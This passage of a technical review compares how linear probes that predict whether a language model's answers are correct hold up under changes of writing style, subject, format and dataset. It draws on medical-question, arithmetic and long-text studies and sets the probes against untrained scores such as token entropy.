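The standard method met the goal on average but missed it badly on some tasks, because it assumes that new questions resemble the calibration data. The version for multiple tasks was much stricter, but it also rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Questions that differ from the calibration data can therefore make a probe's threshold unreliable, as well as its ranking.

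### Separating style, subject and dataset

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these differences in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 US medical exam questions from MedQA, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style.

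| Change | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing styles | 0.10 |
| New dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| New dataset: MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 0.21 |

Of the three new styles, clinical shorthand reduced AUROC the most. Training on all three plus textbook prose recovered about 0.06 of AUROC on the new styles.

The question format did not cause the large loss on MedMCQA. The researchers had 100 of its questions rewritten to look like MedQA questions, without changing the answers, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's writers constructed the wrong answers, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not test it. All the answers were supplied rather than generated by the model, so the losses may differ on a model's own mistakes.

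The style change in this study also hurt P(True), even though that score is untrained. P(True) lost 0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe, probably because unusual wording makes it harder for the model to judge an answer. Over the four styles, the probe scored higher than P(True) by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two Gemma models but by no more than 0.01 on the larger Qwen and Llama models.

### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

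Writing the same problem in words instead of numerals is an extreme change of format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums such as "44 + 22 =" and the same sums in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with numerals, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish and 7% with Italian.

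For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained two probes on 2,000 problems written in numerals to predict, using the last prompt token, whether the model would answer correctly. On problems in numerals, the probe trained on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93, and the probe trained on activations inside a feed-forward layer had an AUROC of 0.92. These high figures may partly reflect obvious features of the problems, such as how many numbers a sum contains.

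The researchers then applied the probes to the problems in words and compared them with three other predictors. Two were output-level scores: the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its first answer token. The third, "circuit loading", uses activations but no correctness labels. To compute it, the researchers paired sums written in numerals with the same sums with plus and minus signs swapped. They found the 1% of feed-forward units that did most to make the model prefer its answer to the original sum over its answer to the swapped one, then measured how strongly those units contributed to each problem in words.

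A linear model used all five predictors to predict whether each answer was right. Each predictor's share of the explained variance was the average amount it added, over every possible order of adding the five.

| Language | First-token entropy | Circuit loading |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| Spanish | 20.4% | 5.3% |
| Italian | 11.1% | 6.0% |

Neither probe had a larger share than circuit loading in any language, so each explained much less than entropy did in Spanish and Italian. Either probe might still have done as well as entropy on its own, because the two probes probably made similar predictions and this method divides credit between overlapping predictors. But in Spanish, the two probes' shares added up to at most about 11%, barely half of entropy's. The probe that was excellent on numerals therefore appears to have been less useful in Spanish than entropy, which needed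 no training.

Circuit loading improved the predictions in all three languages even when the model also included both output-level scores. The activations held information beyond these scores in the new formats, but a probe trained on numerals may not be the best way to extract it.

### Comparing transferred probes with untrained scores

When a probe's AUROC falls on a new dataset, the probe may have learned something specific to its training data, or the new errors may be harder for any detector to find. Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.65. If entropy's AUROC also falls, from 0.75 to 0.55, the probe is still the better choice, but if entropy's stays at 0.75, the probe is now worse than a score that needs no labels. A fair transfer test therefore reports the AUROC of output-level scores on the new dataset alongside the probe's, and uses none of that dataset's labels to select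 the probe's layer, token or direction.

Few of the known transfer results include a comparison with uncertainty scores. Obeso and colleagues, for example, measure losses against a probe trained on the new kind of data.

| Shift | Loss of AUROC | Against output-level scores on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers to long texts (Obeso and colleagues, Llama 8B) | About 0.10 | About equal to perplexity |
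| Long texts to trivia answers (Obeso and colleagues, Llama 8B) | Up to 0.05 | – |
| Between FinQA and TAT-QA (Wang) | 0.07–0.16 | Usually worse |
| MedQA to MMLU's medical questions (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.12 | – |
| MedQA to MedMCQA (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.21 | – |

Armstrong and colleagues tested their direction for school science questions on other multiple-choice tasks. It helped their smaller models on TruthfulQA, though much less than the direction for TruthfulQA did, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. Orgad and colleagues included an untrained score in their transfer tests, and the transferred probes rarely beat it.

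Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, only Llama's probe still did better on new datasets, on average, than always guessing the more common label.

#### Moving between benchmarks

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on seven benchmarks in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. For Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.79 on new datasets in the same format, but only 0.60 on datasets in other formats. A classifier with just three inputs, token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states vary from layer to layer, scored 0.76 in the same format and 0.75 in other formats. With so few inputs, it had less opportunity to learn details specific to one dataset.

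Token entropy alone averaged 0.42 across formats in this test, but the researchers had passed it through a classifier trained on the original dataset, so the result isn't a fair measure of entropy as an untrained score. An average below chance suggests that the classifier often learned the wrong direction for the new dataset.

#### Moving between subjects in long texts

A second experiment used untrained scores without modification. Srey and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's long texts into individual claims and trained a linear probe on 256 labeled claims from biographies. They tested it on other claims from the same set and on eight new sets covering artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks, films and additional biographies.

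| Detector | Original biographies | Average of eight new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Token entropy | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.661 | 0.672 |

The probe beat entropy by 0.11 on the original biographies but trailed it by 0.06 on the new sets. Entropy did better on seven of the eight, and the two methods were practically equal on events.

The change of subject may not be the main cause, since the probe scored only 0.647 on the new biographies. The two sets of biographies were also labeled differently, because the grading model had reference evidence for the original claims but not for the new ones. It marked 33% of the original claims as correct and 67% of the new ones. The probe may have learned something about the original labels that did not apply elsewhere.

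The small training set probably hurt the probe too, since its average AUROC on the new sets rose from 0.581 with 64 labeled claims to 0.608 with 128 and 0.620 with 256. Probes can keep their advantage on a new subject, though. The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues, which had far more training data and the same labeling procedure throughout, kept their lead on the medical questions in HealthBench.

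Srey and colleagues also tested an option for users who have no labeled long texts. They trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven benchmarks and applied them to the claims. Probes on compact inputs, such as the variation between layers, were among the best detectors for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, untrained scores were often as good or better.
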